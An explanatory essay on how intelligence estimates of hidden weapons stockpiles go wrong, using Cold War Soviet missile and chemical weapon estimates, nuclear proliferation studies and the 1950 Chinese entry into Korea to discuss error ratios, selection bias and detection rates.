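# Why intelligence estimates understate the size of hidden stockpiles

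## Measuring the error in a stockpile estimate

Governments hide how many weapons, troops and supplies they have, and other governments' intelligence services try to estimate the numbers. These services have often detected a secret build-up but greatly underestimated its size. In the late 1960s, American analysts had reports of arms reaching Communist forces in South Vietnam through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville, but badly underestimated the tonnage. Analysts also overestimate. A decade earlier, American analysts had credited the Soviet Union with bombers and missiles that it never built. Determining whether underestimates are more common requires a way to measure how wrong an estimate was, and some care about what the analysts were trying to count.

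### Who makes the estimates

The most formal intelligence product in the United States is the National Intelligence Estimate, or NIE. Ford (1993), in *Estimative Intelligence*, traces the system to the autumn of 1950. American intelligence had just failed to give clear warning of North Korea's invasion of the South, and a few months later it failed again over China's entry into the war. The system was meant to make all the agencies pool their information and commit to a joint judgment.

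The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the writing of National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011), the council circulates terms of reference, one or more analysts write a draft, senior officials from all the agencies review it, sometimes at great length, and then the agency heads and the Director consider it. An agency that disagrees can have its view printed in the text or in a footnote. During the Cold War, American officials used the agreed figures in the NIEs on Soviet strategic forces to plan their own forces and negotiate arms treaties, so an error in those figures could affect both.

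The measured error in an estimate can depend on which agency's figure is used, including figures from dissenting footnotes. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff's chapter in a CIA history, describes how the agencies disagreed about Soviet intercontinental missiles around 1960. Army and Navy intelligence gave low figures, the Air Force gave very high ones, and the CIA's were in between. A critic who chooses the agency afterwards can make the record look better or worse, so a fair test specifies in advance which agency's figures it will use.

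Banco and Landay (2026), in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, reported for Reuters that the CIA stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025 and that the council's output has slowed, though the Director's office maintains that output is close to the historical trend. A later version of the story, quoted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, adds that the CIA has recently begun co-authoring some of the assessments again. Britain's rough counterpart to the council is the Joint Intelligence Committee, whose assessments draw on the work of several agencies.

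### What the sources can count

The evidence comes mostly from human sources, intercepted signals, and aerial or satellite images. Each can be excellent for detecting whether there is activity but poor for measuring how much.

A human source who has seen a secret weapons programme's full records can, in principle, report the total stockpile. But few people in such a programme have seen those records, and most know only their own workshop or depot. The Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation of the 2003 war, quotes an account of one report that gave the volume of each type of chemical agent Iraq held, and hence the size of the whole stockpile. Such a figure is very attractive to an analyst who has no other. But the Inquiry also quotes a finding that Britain's foreign intelligence service had no agents with first-hand knowledge of Iraq's weapons programmes, so most of the reporting was inference.

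Signals include conversations, orders and the radio and radar traces of equipment in use. An intercepted delivery note may give an exact quantity, but only for one delivery. According to Garthoff, radar and other listening stations in Turkey gave the United States its first substantial intelligence on Soviet missile development in 1954 and 1955 because they were near the test range at Kapustin Yar. Watching tests can show that a missile works and how far it flies, but not how many missiles the army has received.

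Imagery is the closest method to a direct count if the objects are large and stand outdoors. U-2 photographs of Soviet aircraft plants helped the CIA cut its inflated estimates of heavy bombers by 1958, and in 1961 satellite photographs were the main evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed only a handful of its first intercontinental missiles. For crated rifles in a warehouse, an analyst can measure the roof in a photograph and work out how many would fit under it, but not how many are there. A satellite that passes over a depot twice as often will also photograph more trucks there, whether or not traffic has grown, so analysts can mistake more frequent coverage for more traffic.

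Combining sources can help less than expected because the sources may share evidence. Suppose an informant reports that a factory is operating again, and a photograph shows trucks at its gate. If the informant was also relying on the trucks, the analysts have only one observation, and they still don't know how much the factory produces.

### Existence, direction and scale

People tend to confuse three questions about a hidden programme: whether it exists, whether it is growing or shrinking, and how large it is. These questions need very different amounts of evidence.

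One good photograph of a missile on its launcher shows that the missile exists. Two photographs of the same depot taken a year apart, with more missiles in the later one, are strong evidence that the stockpile is growing, though the owner may have moved missiles from somewhere else. The size of the stockpile is the total across every place where missiles might be, and each unexamined place adds an unknown amount. Sightings can therefore prove only a minimum. To set an upper limit, analysts need to cover every possible location or have a sound way of estimating the detection rate, the share of the real stockpile that they have seen.

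Officials sometimes carefully separate the question of whether a stockpile exists from the question of how large it is. Sir John Scarlett, a former chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, told the Iraq Inquiry that by 2001 the assessment was that Iraq retained some chemical agents and weapons, but with "no details on locations or quantities". Such an assessment seldom goes without a figure for long, because a minister or a general planning a campaign needs one.

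Confirming that a stockpile exists is easier than showing that it doesn't. The October 2002 NIE on Iraq judged that the country probably had chemical weapons stockpiles of up to 500 metric tons. *Case Study* (US WMD Commission, 2005) recounts that investigators found no substantial stockpiles after the invasion. No single photograph could have shown this before the war, because establishing that a country has no stockpile requires searching nearly everywhere. A good estimate of a stockpile's size requires the same coverage.

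Stockpiles are also confused with flows. A stockpile is the quantity held on a given date, while a flow is the quantity that enters or leaves the stockpile over a period, such as missiles built per year or tons of ammunition fired per month. Collectors often find flows easier to see because moving goods involves roads, ports and radios. But a factory that makes 100 missiles a year may have supplied a stockpile of 300 or of 1,500, depending on when it opened and what has happened to the missiles since. A stockpile can also keep growing while the flow into it falls, as when the factory halves its output but nobody fires or scraps any missiles.

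Measuring the error also requires separating estimates of current stockpiles from forecasts. In their annual threat assessment for 2026, the American intelligence agencies estimated that about 3,000 foreign missiles could threaten the United States now and expected more than 16,000 by 2035, according to the Estonian broadcaster ERR in *USA luureagentuurid toetavad Trumpi välispoliitilisi seisukohti*. The current estimate can be wrong only about missiles that already exist, but the forecast includes any such error and also assumes a net increase of roughly 1,400 missiles a year, which several governments have yet to decide on.

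Forecasts go wrong for reasons that have little to do with hiding. Garthoff records that a December 1957 National Intelligence Estimate forecast up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. The real number in 1961 was four, because Soviet leaders had chosen to wait for a better missile, and no count of missiles in 1957 could have revealed that choice. In June 1961 the Air Force forecast up to 1,450 by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union reached in 1971. That error can be measured as a large overstatement of quantity or as a forecast that was about five years early.

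### The error ratio

The simplest measure of error is to divide the estimate by the actual quantity:

r = estimate / actual

The ratio r is the estimate divided by the true number, so it is below 1 when the estimate is too low and above 1 when it is too high. In January 1960 Nikita Khrushchev declared that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men. The US National Intelligence Estimate at the time had put the number at 4,325,000. If Khrushchev's figure was right, r was 1.19.

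A ratio allows comparison between stockpiles of very different sizes. Being wrong by 500 is a disaster with intercontinental missiles and nothing at all with soldiers. The ratio has one awkward property, though. Every possible understatement has to fit between 0 and 1, while overstatements have the whole range from 1 to infinity. Percentages have the same fault, since nobody can underestimate by more than 100%. Taking the logarithm of r removes it. With logarithms to base 2, each step of 1 is a doubling or a halving. For a true stockpile of 1,000:

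| Estimate | r | Percentage error | log₂ r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.25 | −75% | −2 |
| 400 | 0.4 | −60% | −1.32 |
| 500 | 0.5 | −50% | −1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 2,000 | 2 | +100% | +1 |
| 4,000 | 4 | +300% | +2 |

On a logarithmic scale, estimates of half and double the true size are equally far from the truth. Logarithms are also useful because analysts usually reach a total by multiplying, for example the number of depots by the number of missiles in each. Errors in the parts then multiply too, so their logarithms add. If analysts know of half the depots and underestimate the missiles in each by 20%, the ratio of their estimate to the true total is r = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. In base-2 logarithms, that is −1 + (−0.32) = −1.32.

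The choice of scale can determine whether a set of estimates appears to lean high or low. If one estimate has r = 0.5 and another has r = 2, their plain average is 1.25, which suggests a tendency to overstate, but their log errors average zero. Now suppose ten estimates each have r = 0.4, and add the 1957 missile forecast, whose upper figure gives an r of 125. The plain average of the eleven is about 11.7. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.67, and the median is 0.4. The plain average alone would suggest that these estimators greatly overstate stockpiles, even though ten of the eleven estimates were less than half the true size.

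Overestimates and underestimates of the same size can do different amounts of harm. Garthoff describes Cold War estimators who leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only provide surplus insurance. That judgment about consequences belongs in the decision about how many missiles to buy. If it gets into the estimate, nobody can tell afterwards how much of r came from evidence and how much from caution. For the same reason, an "up to" figure is a poor numerator. The 500 missiles and the 500 tons were both the tops of ranges, and starting from the top of a range makes the estimators look more inclined to exaggerate than they were.

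The ratio also doesn't work as a measure of error when either the estimate or the true figure is zero. In an August 1950 memorandum, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs available for use, when it had no stockpile of ready weapons, so the ratio is undefined. If estimators miss a stockpile completely, r is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. Both are errors about whether a stockpile exists, and they must be listed separately. Omitting them would make both overestimates and underestimates look less serious than they were.

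### Where the actual figure comes from

The denominator of the ratio, the ground truth, is the best later evidence of the real quantity. It usually comes from records captured in a war or opened after one, from defectors, from the owner's declarations, or from inspectors on the spot. These sources are all better than what the estimators had, but each has weaknesses. Captured records may omit items that the clerks never received or that somebody stole. A defector, like a spy, knows only his own part of the programme, and the owner has the most reason to distort a declaration.

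Khrushchev's troop figure shows how inconsistent definitions can distort r. The NIE's estimate of 4,325,000 left out an estimated 400,000 armed security and border guards, and Khrushchev's figure probably left them out too. Adding the guards only to the American estimate would have raised r from 1.19 to 1.30, even though the underlying estimate was no less accurate. Some in the CIA thought Khrushchev's number might be correct, and the agency's director, Allen Dulles, ordered a review of the evidence.

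Even inspection in Iraq relied partly on estimation. United Nations inspectors worked in the country until 1998, but when an Australian parliamentary committee wanted a baseline for judging the pre-war intelligence, it could give only the "estimated level" of Iraq's holdings when inspections stopped. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched for the weapons, had far more access than any spy could have had. Iraq still held too many conventional munitions for the team to examine them all, so it went to the sites where chemical weapons were most likely to be. Its judgment that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 is well supported, but it is still an inference from a search of selected sites.

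Old stockpile figures can support claims about large errors in an estimate, but few claims about small ones, because the figures themselves may be wrong. Suppose the figure used as ground truth could be off by a factor of 1.5 either way. An measured r of 0.4 could then be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.6, which is an understatement across the whole range. A measured r of 0.8 could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, so the estimate might be too low or too high.

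### An invented example

Suppose a country keeps its missiles in 25 depots. Each depot held 24 missiles last year and holds 40 this year, so the stockpile has grown from 600 to 1,000. A foreign intelligence service knows of ten of the depots and has clear photographs of them from both years. Its analysts count 240 missiles last year and 400 this year. They correctly report that the country has a missile force and that the force is growing fast, but they put its size at 400 instead of 1,000.

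The analysts are right that the stockpile exists and is growing. They also have the correct growth rate, since their estimate rose from 240 to 400 missiles in a year while the true stockpile rose from 600 to 1,000, and both are increases of two-thirds. But their estimate of its size is too low. The ratio of estimated to true size, r, is 400 / 1,000 = 0.4, and log₂ r is −1.32, so the true stockpile is two and a half times what they reported. They underestimate the number of new missiles by the same factor, at 160 a year instead of 400.

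If a defector from one of the ten depots confirms the count there, and intercepted messages confirm the deliveries, the analysts will feel surer of their estimate of 400. They have some reason to, because 400 is an accurate count of the missiles at the ten depots. But the other 600 missiles are in places that neither the defector nor the messages covered.

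## How often estimates have been too low

Invented examples can't show whether real estimates tend to be too high or too low, because whoever invents them chooses the error. Testing this requires selecting real estimates without regard to how they turned out, then comparing each one with the truth. Few people have tried. The best-known attempt found almost only understatement, while a later study of nuclear weapons programmes found mostly overstatement.

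### Fifty-one forecasts of Soviet forces

By the early 1970s many American writers on arms control believed that their government always overestimated Soviet forces and then built too many weapons in response. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested this belief in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He went through the US Secretary of Defense's annual Posture Statements from 1962 to 1972 and took every long-term prediction of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that he could check by mid-1972. He left out short-term predictions, which mostly concerned launchers the Soviets had already started building. This gave him 51 predictions, each with a low and a high figure.

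The low figure never exceeded the actual number. The midpoint exceeded it twice, and the high figure reached it nine times. The average ratios of predicted to actual numbers were:

| Soviet force | Predictions | Low | Midpoint | High | Midpoint, increase only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles (ICBMs) | 11 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
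| Heavy bombers | 14 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.98 | – |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 | – |

The last column is the harsher test. When each prediction was made, the Soviets already had many launchers in service or under construction, and the Americans knew about most of them, so part of every forecast was a count of existing launchers. Wohlstetter subtracted that part from both the forecast and the outcome, after allowing seven months for information to arrive. Suppose 600 launchers are in service or under construction, the forecast is 800, and the actual number turns out to be 1,200. The forecast is 0.67 of the total, but the forecasters expected only 200 new launchers and there were 600, a ratio of 0.33. Both ratios are roughly the averages for ICBMs.

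With bombers the mistake was a different one. The forecasters kept expecting the Soviet Union to retire its older aircraft, and it kept them.

This record is lopsided, but it is weaker evidence than 51 independent predictions would be. If each midpoint had an independent, even chance of landing above the truth, the odds of two or fewer doing so would be about six in ten trillion. However, the predictions cover only four quantities over a decade, and a Secretary whose estimate for 1970 was too low one year was likely to be too low again the next. If we count only four results, all low, the odds are one in sixteen. The four may also share a cause. Wohlstetter blamed a belief, popular in Washington, that the Soviets needed only enough missiles to destroy a few American cities and so would stop at a modest number. In January 1968 the Posture Statement reported that Soviet operational launchers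 had grown from 340 to 720 in one year, but it still predicted a slowdown.

Posture Statements are also political documents that support a budget, not intelligence estimates. Wohlstetter chose them because they contained precise numbers, and because the Secretary had said that his high figures were above the highest in the national estimates. If so, the intelligence agencies' forecasts should have been even lower. Garthoff's figures from the National Intelligence Estimates are consistent with this. In October 1964 the agencies forecast 400–700 ICBM launchers by mid-1970, and a year later they raised the forecast to 500–800. The Soviet Union had 1,371 by then. In 1966 they forecast 800–1,200 for mid-1976, by which time an arms agreement had capped the force at 1,601. The midpoints of these three forecasts were 0.40, 0.47 and 0.62 of the real numbers.

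The "actual" numbers in the 1974 study are American estimates made after the launchers were in place. This matters less than it might, because missile silos are large and satellites could photograph them. But that visibility also limits what the study can show about hidden stockpiles, which is a bigger problem. For launchers that the Soviets had already started, American estimates of how many would be complete by a given date were on average 3% too low for ICBMs and 2% too high for submarine missiles. Garthoff also found that the agencies' mid-1960s estimates of current and near-term ICBM numbers were accurate. The Americans could count existing launchers, and their errors came from predicting what Soviet leaders would order next.

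Wohlstetter thought that officials sometimes overestimate, sometimes underestimate "and sometimes even get it right". He had set out to refute the claim that they "invariably" overestimate, and the 51 predictions he examined are more than enough to do that.

### The missile gap

His case would have been weaker if he had started his list five years earlier, because it would have included the "missile gap" forecasts. From 1957, American analysts expected a Soviet lead in ICBMs that never came.

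Until March 1957, the agencies expected the first Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM that August and put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit in October. According to Garthoff, the agencies then brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959 in something of a panic. They forecast 100 missiles by mid-1959 and a fast build-up after that, in an estimate that gave up to 500 for mid-1961. As late as August 1960, they forecast up to 700 by mid-1963. The force levelled off at 209 launchers in 1963, so the top of that range was 3.3 times the actual number.

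The published figures were no better. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, an official's recollection of the episode, describes American newspapers crediting the Soviets with hundreds of operational launchers while John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his presidential campaign. As Wohlstetter points out, Nikita Khrushchev did what he could to make the world believe in a large ICBM programme, so the Soviet government was hiding how little it had.

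The evidence at the time allowed very different readings. Soviet ICBM testing paused for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959. Air Force intelligence thought the Soviets had stopped testing because the missile worked and they were busy deploying it. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly thought the missile had problems.

An internal CIA history (1975) treats the estimates of late 1959 as the turning point, partly because two of them projected the number of launchers and gave less emphasis to missile totals. A missile could sit in a factory or warehouse, but an ICBM of that period needed a large launch site that a satellite could find. The change means that the "four missiles" of 1961 were really four launchers. As Garthoff notes, the estimates left out missiles in reserve or on their way from the factory. Strictly speaking, then, we can't judge from the missile gap or the 51 forecasts how well the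 Americans estimated the Soviet missile stockpile.

Satellites settled the matter by showing where there were no launchers. According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* from 1961, the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBM deployment was most likely. They had found only five confirmed or possible complexes there, so they could set an upper limit on the total. In a dissent to *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), the Air Force's intelligence chief still argued for about 50 operational launchers, partly because the Soviets had had 18 months to deploy them and their foreign policy was so aggressive. A later estimate in the State Department records confirmed the four launchers, all at one complex.

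During the same years the same agencies badly underestimated a different Soviet force: medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* from the missile gap period anticipated only "relatively modest programs" for missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles. The force eventually reached 709 launchers, and the agencies approached that number in steps:

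| Date of estimate | Launchers expected when the force levelled off | Midpoint / actual |
|---|---|---|
| December 1960 | 250 | 0.35 |
| June 1961 | 275–300 | 0.41 |
| September 1961 | 350–450 | 0.56 |
| July 1962 | 550–650 | 0.85 |
| March 1963 | 700–750 | 1.02 |

By the last of these dates, about 600 launchers were complete and 75 more were under construction, so little was left to forecast. In the September 1961 estimate, the agencies cut their ICBM figures sharply and raised their medium-range figures, but the ICBM figures were still too high and the medium-range figures were still far too low.

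Wohlstetter observed that the overestimate of ICBMs and the underestimate of medium-range launchers roughly cancelled out. In August 1960 the agencies' top figure for ICBMs in 1963 was 700, and they expected 250 medium-range launchers, for a total of 950. The Soviet Union levelled off at 209 ICBMs and 709 medium-range launchers, a total of 918, so comparing only the totals would have hidden both errors.

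Estimates of Soviet bombers had followed the same pattern a few years before. Garthoff reports that the agencies projected 700–800 heavy bombers, which could reach America, but the Soviets never had more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers. The agencies also expected medium bombers to level off at about 700 by 1958, but by 1960 there were more than twice as many.

British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but came closer on the ICBMs because they started from different assumptions about what the Soviets would do. For most of the period, they did poorly on the medium-range missiles, even though those were the ones that threatened Britain.

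### Nuclear weapons programmes

The main evidence for overestimation comes from a study of nuclear weapons programmes rather than hidden stockpiles. The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount compared American intelligence on programmes in 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, with what historians later learned. In *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that they published in 2014 as *Misestimation*, they concluded that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, reports Montgomery's 2010 count, which was nine overestimates and seven underestimates or correct estimates. Montgomery and Mount mainly blamed policy, meaning that analysts' conclusions tended to follow what their government already thought of the country.

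These results don't contradict the 51 forecasts, because the two studies measure different things. Montgomery and Mount judged how far a country had got towards a bomb, whereas the Soviet forecasts were about how many weapons a country would add to a force it was already building. A programme that is years away from its first weapon can stall, run out of money or lose its political backers, and then everyone who predicted a bomb has overestimated it, even if they described the laboratories perfectly. The Soviet missile force of 1965 was very unlikely to vanish like that, and it had plenty of room to outgrow expectations.

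Later evidence can also change how an estimate of progress is scored. In 2010 Montgomery considered American warnings about uranium enrichment in North Korea dubious. That November, North Korea showed the visiting American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall full of centrifuges.

Alexander Bollfrass got nearly the opposite result. He reports in Good Authority, a political science site, that underestimates of nuclear progress have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. He also found that American and British assessments were correct well over 90% of the time, while those by continental European services were wrong half the time. Assessments were less accurate for larger and more complex programmes.

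Two careful counts of American nuclear intelligence disagree widely, probably partly because they scored different things. Montgomery and Mount gave each country a single verdict, so one alarming period could decide the result for several decades. Bollfrass compared individual estimates with the state of the programme at the time. The difference matters for a country like India, which one could fairly score as an overestimate, an underestimate or both. Bollfrass's *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* describes an American estimate of October 1964 that India could have about a dozen weapons by 1970. India had no arsenal until roughly two decades after that date. American and British analysts then gave no warning of India's nuclear test in May 1974, and after the test they overestimated how eager India was to turn its device into weapons.

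The period matters as well. Nicholas Miller, in *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), scored close to 200 American assessments of whether particular countries would seek nuclear weapons, all from 1957 to 1966, and found nearly 80% correct. The success rate is less impressive than it sounds, since most countries never seek a bomb and a forecaster who always said "no" would do well. The direction of the errors is more informative. The percentages in Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* imply these counts:

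| Period | Predicted a weapons effort, wrong | Predicted none, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 18 of 32 | 4 of 11 |
| 1960–66 | 8 of 51 | 13 of 105 |

In the late 1950s false alarms outnumbered misses by more than four to one. A few years later misses outnumbered false alarms, although the two rates were close to equal and analysts were by then making far more predictions that nothing would happen. Miller attributes the change to analysts learning from their early failures. A researcher who sampled only 1957 and 1958 would have concluded that American intelligence was alarmist by nature.

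Almost none of this work is about stockpiles. One of the few estimates of a quantity of material comes from West Germany's foreign intelligence service, which suggested a few days after India's nuclear test that India might have 60–80 kilograms of plutonium. Bollfrass thinks that was probably too low.

### Soviet chemical weapons

Soviet chemical weapons are a more relevant example, because they were a stockpile that the Soviet Union hid. Western governments seem to have greatly overestimated its size.

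In June 1970 CIA analysts tried to estimate the size of the Soviet chemical weapons stockpile from the roofs of the buildings that might contain it. CIA's *Soviet Offensive Chemical Warfare Capabilities* (1970) lists nine sites with some sign of chemical weapons activity, none of them confirmed. The analysts multiplied the roof area by a storage density based on American practice and on Soviet articles about storing explosives and pesticides. They used 3¾ tons per 100 square feet for agent in bulk containers and 1⅓ tons for agent in shells and bombs. Since they didn't know the mix, they assumed a bulk share of one-third to two-thirds, which gave 2.1 to 2.9 tons per 100 square feet.

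The sites with stronger evidence had 754,000 square feet of suitable roof, so the best estimate was 15,800–21,900 tons. Adding the sites with the weakest evidence and some large storage tanks gave a maximum of 37,000–48,000 tons. Both ranges were for storage capacity, and some of the buildings might have held gas masks.

Sixteen years later, a defence minister told the British Parliament that the Soviet stockpile held some 300,000 tonnes of nerve agent alone (Hansard, 1986). In December 1987 the Soviet government announced that it had no more than 50,000 tons of agent of all kinds. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Disclose Size of Chemical Arms Stockpile* reports that the announcement was a response to Western speculation that the stockpile held 250,000 to 700,000 tons.

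The British government didn't believe the Soviet Union's claim that it had 50,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. In March 1989 a minister correctly said that the Soviets had offered no supporting data, and claimed that the real stockpile was several times larger (Hansard 1989). Later that year an opposition MP stated in a question that the US Defense Intelligence Agency had cut its estimate from 300,000 tonnes to under 75,000 (Hansard, *chemical weapons*). The minister's reply didn't mention the cut. The official line was still "several times greater" in 1990 (Hansard 1990), but by June 1992 the minister would say only that the stockpile was "greater than" 50,000 tonnes (Hansard, *chemical weapons*).

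Russia eventually declared nearly 40,000 tonnes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons*. About 32,200 tons of it was nerve agent. If the declaration is right, the 1986 British figure was more than nine times too high, and even the Defense Intelligence Agency's reduced ceiling was nearly twice the real total.

There are reasons to doubt the declaration. The Center of Ecological Policy of Russia (1994) argued that the Soviet Union had produced many times the declared amount and buried it. Buried agent is no longer part of a usable stockpile, but nobody has established how much was buried or when, so an estimate that was far too high for 1987 might have been closer for an earlier year. The Federation of American Scientists also mentions reports of more than 50,000 tons plus another 32,300 tons of phosphorus agents. Nerve agents are phosphorus compounds, and 32,300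 tons is close to the declared amount of nerve agent, so the two figures may include some of the same material. Even counted in full, they total about 82,000 tons, well short of 300,000.

For the high estimates to be right, nearly all of the stockpile had to come from past production that nobody had seen. The 1970 paper found virtually no evidence of large-scale production since the early 1950s. CIA's *Soviet Chemical Warfare Agent Production Program* credited the Soviets with making only a few hundred tons a year, though it warned that large amounts could have escaped notice. At 500 tons a year, making 300,000 tons would take 600 years.

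Hiding a stockpile makes estimates of it less accurate, but not necessarily lower. The cautious approach of 1970 gave a best estimate of about half the amount later declared, while other people looking at the same closed country arrived at a number many times larger. Secrecy had removed the evidence for both an upper and a lower limit.

### How cases get onto the list

Most people who argue about intelligence failures cite famous cases instead of counting how often estimates were wrong. Whether a case becomes famous depends a lot on whether the estimate was too high or too low. Bollfrass complains that scholars and journalists look at big, unrepresentative failures, and that inquiries and news investigations expose mistakes rather than ordinary competence.

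Underestimates tend to be easier to discover than overestimates, because the hidden weapons turn up on a battlefield or at a test site. An overestimate can go unnoticed for decades. Suppose analysts make 100 estimates, of which 50 are half the true figure and 50 are double it, so that they lean neither way overall. If six in ten of the underestimates cause a scandal and only two in ten of the overestimates do, a historian who studies only the scandals will find 30 underestimates and 10 overestimates, and will wrongly conclude that analysts tend to guess low.

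Politics can instead draw attention to overestimates. The missile gap figured in a presidential election, and Wohlstetter complained that this one overestimate had produced many confessions and doctoral theses, while a much longer run of underestimates went unnoticed. Iraq accounts for two of the known errors. Analysts underestimated its nuclear programme before 1991, and by 2002 they wrongly believed it had hidden weapons. Both errors were discovered after a war gave inspectors access.

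A list of secret build-ups that turned out to be surprisingly large is the worst sample for judging how often estimates are too low. The compiler chose the cases by their outcome, so the list would contain only underestimates even if analysts were unbiased.

Studies cannot include programmes that nobody has ever found, which are the most complete underestimates possible. Argentina's secret uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, begun in 1978, was nearly such a case. Bollfrass describes how British analysts wrote several assessments of the Argentine programme in 1979 and 1980 without knowing that the plant existed. They were probably right that Argentina had no weapons programme, but they missed an important part of its nuclear capability. We know this because Argentina's president announced the plant in November 1983. If the government had quietly abandoned it a year earlier, those assessments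 might now count as complete successes. Analysts also had to guess the Soviet warhead total until a Russian minister disclosed a figure in 1993.

Counts of how often estimates were too low probably miss some cases, and lists of famous intelligence failures probably overrepresent them. There is no good way to tell how far these two biases offset each other.

### When understatement is common

The direction of the error seems to depend heavily on whether the quantity is growing. Soviet military manpower is a useful example because it both rose and fell. According to Garthoff, the armed forces grew from under 4 million in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, then shrank to around 4 million by the late 1950s. American estimates in the early and middle 1950s stayed between 4 and 4.5 million. That was about 30% too low at the peak, and by 1960, when Khrushchev gave his figure of 3.6 million, the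 American number was too high. Analysts who hardly change their estimate will understate a growing force and overstate a shrinking one. This is a reason to expect low estimates of a secret build-up, even if analysts are not timid.

Whether an estimate is too high or too low also depends partly on whether the build-up has begun. The worst overestimates in the Soviet record, of heavy bombers and early ICBMs, were forecasts of mass deployment that hadn't started and never took place on anything like that scale. The worst underestimates were of forces already in production: medium bombers, medium-range missiles and the ICBMs of the later 1960s. Most of the nuclear programmes that Montgomery and Mount studied were closer to the first case. An analyst with solid evidence of continuing deliveries should worry more about estimating too low than one with evidence only of a prototype and a factory.

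Estimates also depend on what the analysts' own government cares about. American agencies twice overestimated the Soviet weapons that could reach America and underestimated those that faced Europe. The analysts' last public embarrassment can matter just as much. Wohlstetter thought that the exposure of the missile gap as false encouraged a swing to the opposite extreme, and the long run of low ICBM forecasts began within about two years of it.

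A rival's motives are harder to use as a guide. A rival that wants to look strong will encourage high estimates, as Khrushchev did, and one that wants to avoid a reaction will encourage low ones. But the Soviet government also said that its chemical stockpile was much smaller than Western governments believed. This was apparently at least partly true, though for years those governments took it as another attempt to hide the stockpile.

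The strongest numerical evidence that estimates run too low is still about missile launchers, which are big, fixed and visible from space, unlike stored shells and rifles. Of the cases here, the chemical weapons one is the closest to a test of how well analysts estimate a stockpile of such items, and that estimate was too high.

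## Units that are never seen

Estimates made by counting tend to be too low because they leave out whatever analysts failed to see. The estimate of the Soviet chemical stockpile was different. Analysts had hardly any weapons to count, so they measured roofs and guessed what was underneath, and their guesses could be too high or too low.

Suppose a rival has N units, which might be divisions, missiles or warheads, and analysts have the same probability p of seeing each one. The number they should expect to count is:

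expected count = N × p

With 100 units and a detection rate p of 0.4, analysts can expect to count 40. If they see or miss each unit independently of the others, the count will fall between about 30 and 50 in 95% of cases.

The 40 is only a minimum, but people can easily mistake it for the total. An analyst writes "at least 40 identified", a colleague shortens it to "40" in a summary, and a general plans to fight 40. Dividing the count by p would correct it, since 40 / 0.4 = 100, but analysts can't get p from a single count. They need other evidence of how many units they are missing, such as the overlap between two partial counts.

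### When more looking doesn't help

The obvious answer to a low detection rate is to look more often. If each reconnaissance flight has a probability q of spotting each unit, then after k flights the detection rate is:

p = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.3, five flights should find 83% of the units and ten should find 97%. But suppose that 60 of the 100 units move only at night and hide by day, and that all the flights take place in daylight. For those 60 units q is zero, however many flights there are. If h is the share of units that this kind of flight can't see, the formula becomes:

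p = (1 − h) × [1 − (1 − q)^k]

| Flights | Expected count, all 100 units visible by day | Expected count, 60 of the 100 hidden by day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 12 |
| 5 | 83 | 33 |
| 10 | 97 | 39 |
| 20 | 100 | 40 |

By the tenth flight, new sightings have nearly stopped in both columns. A count that levels off at 40 shows only how many units this method can find, but analysts may take it for the whole stockpile.

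Concealment is effective because a single measure, such as an order to march at night or a ban on using radios, can hide a whole class of units at once. To find them, the other side needs a different kind of source, such as a prisoner or an intercepted supply order.

### Korea, November 1950

In the autumn of 1950, United Nations forces under Douglas MacArthur were advancing through North Korea towards the Yalu River, the border with China, while Chinese troops were secretly crossing the river into Korea. *The Big Question*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history of the war, reconstructs the Chinese movements. Four armies of three divisions each crossed in mid-October and two more by the end of the month, about 180,000 men in all. Three larger armies followed in the first half of November. By the third week of November, China had 30 divisions in Korea, or about 300,000 men, while the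 accepted American estimate of their strength was between 44,851 and 70,051.

The figure of 300,000 is an estimate that assumes 10,000 men per division. Even if the divisions had averaged 8,000, the top of the American range would have been only 29% of the real number.

Chinese troops in the Korean War marched at night. In the best-documented case, from early 1951, an army covered 286 miles on foot in 16 to 19 days. The men marched from 7 p.m. to 3 a.m. and had to hide themselves, their animals and their equipment by 5:30 a.m. If a unit had to move by day, everyone froze when an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who didn't. The first troops to enter Korea apparently marched in much the same way. American aircraft searched the routes from the Yalu every day, but according to the U.S. Army, they found none of the 300,000 men before ground troops ran into them. On 24 November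 1950, as his final offensive began, MacArthur announced that air reconnaissance along the entire border had shown little sign of hostile activity.

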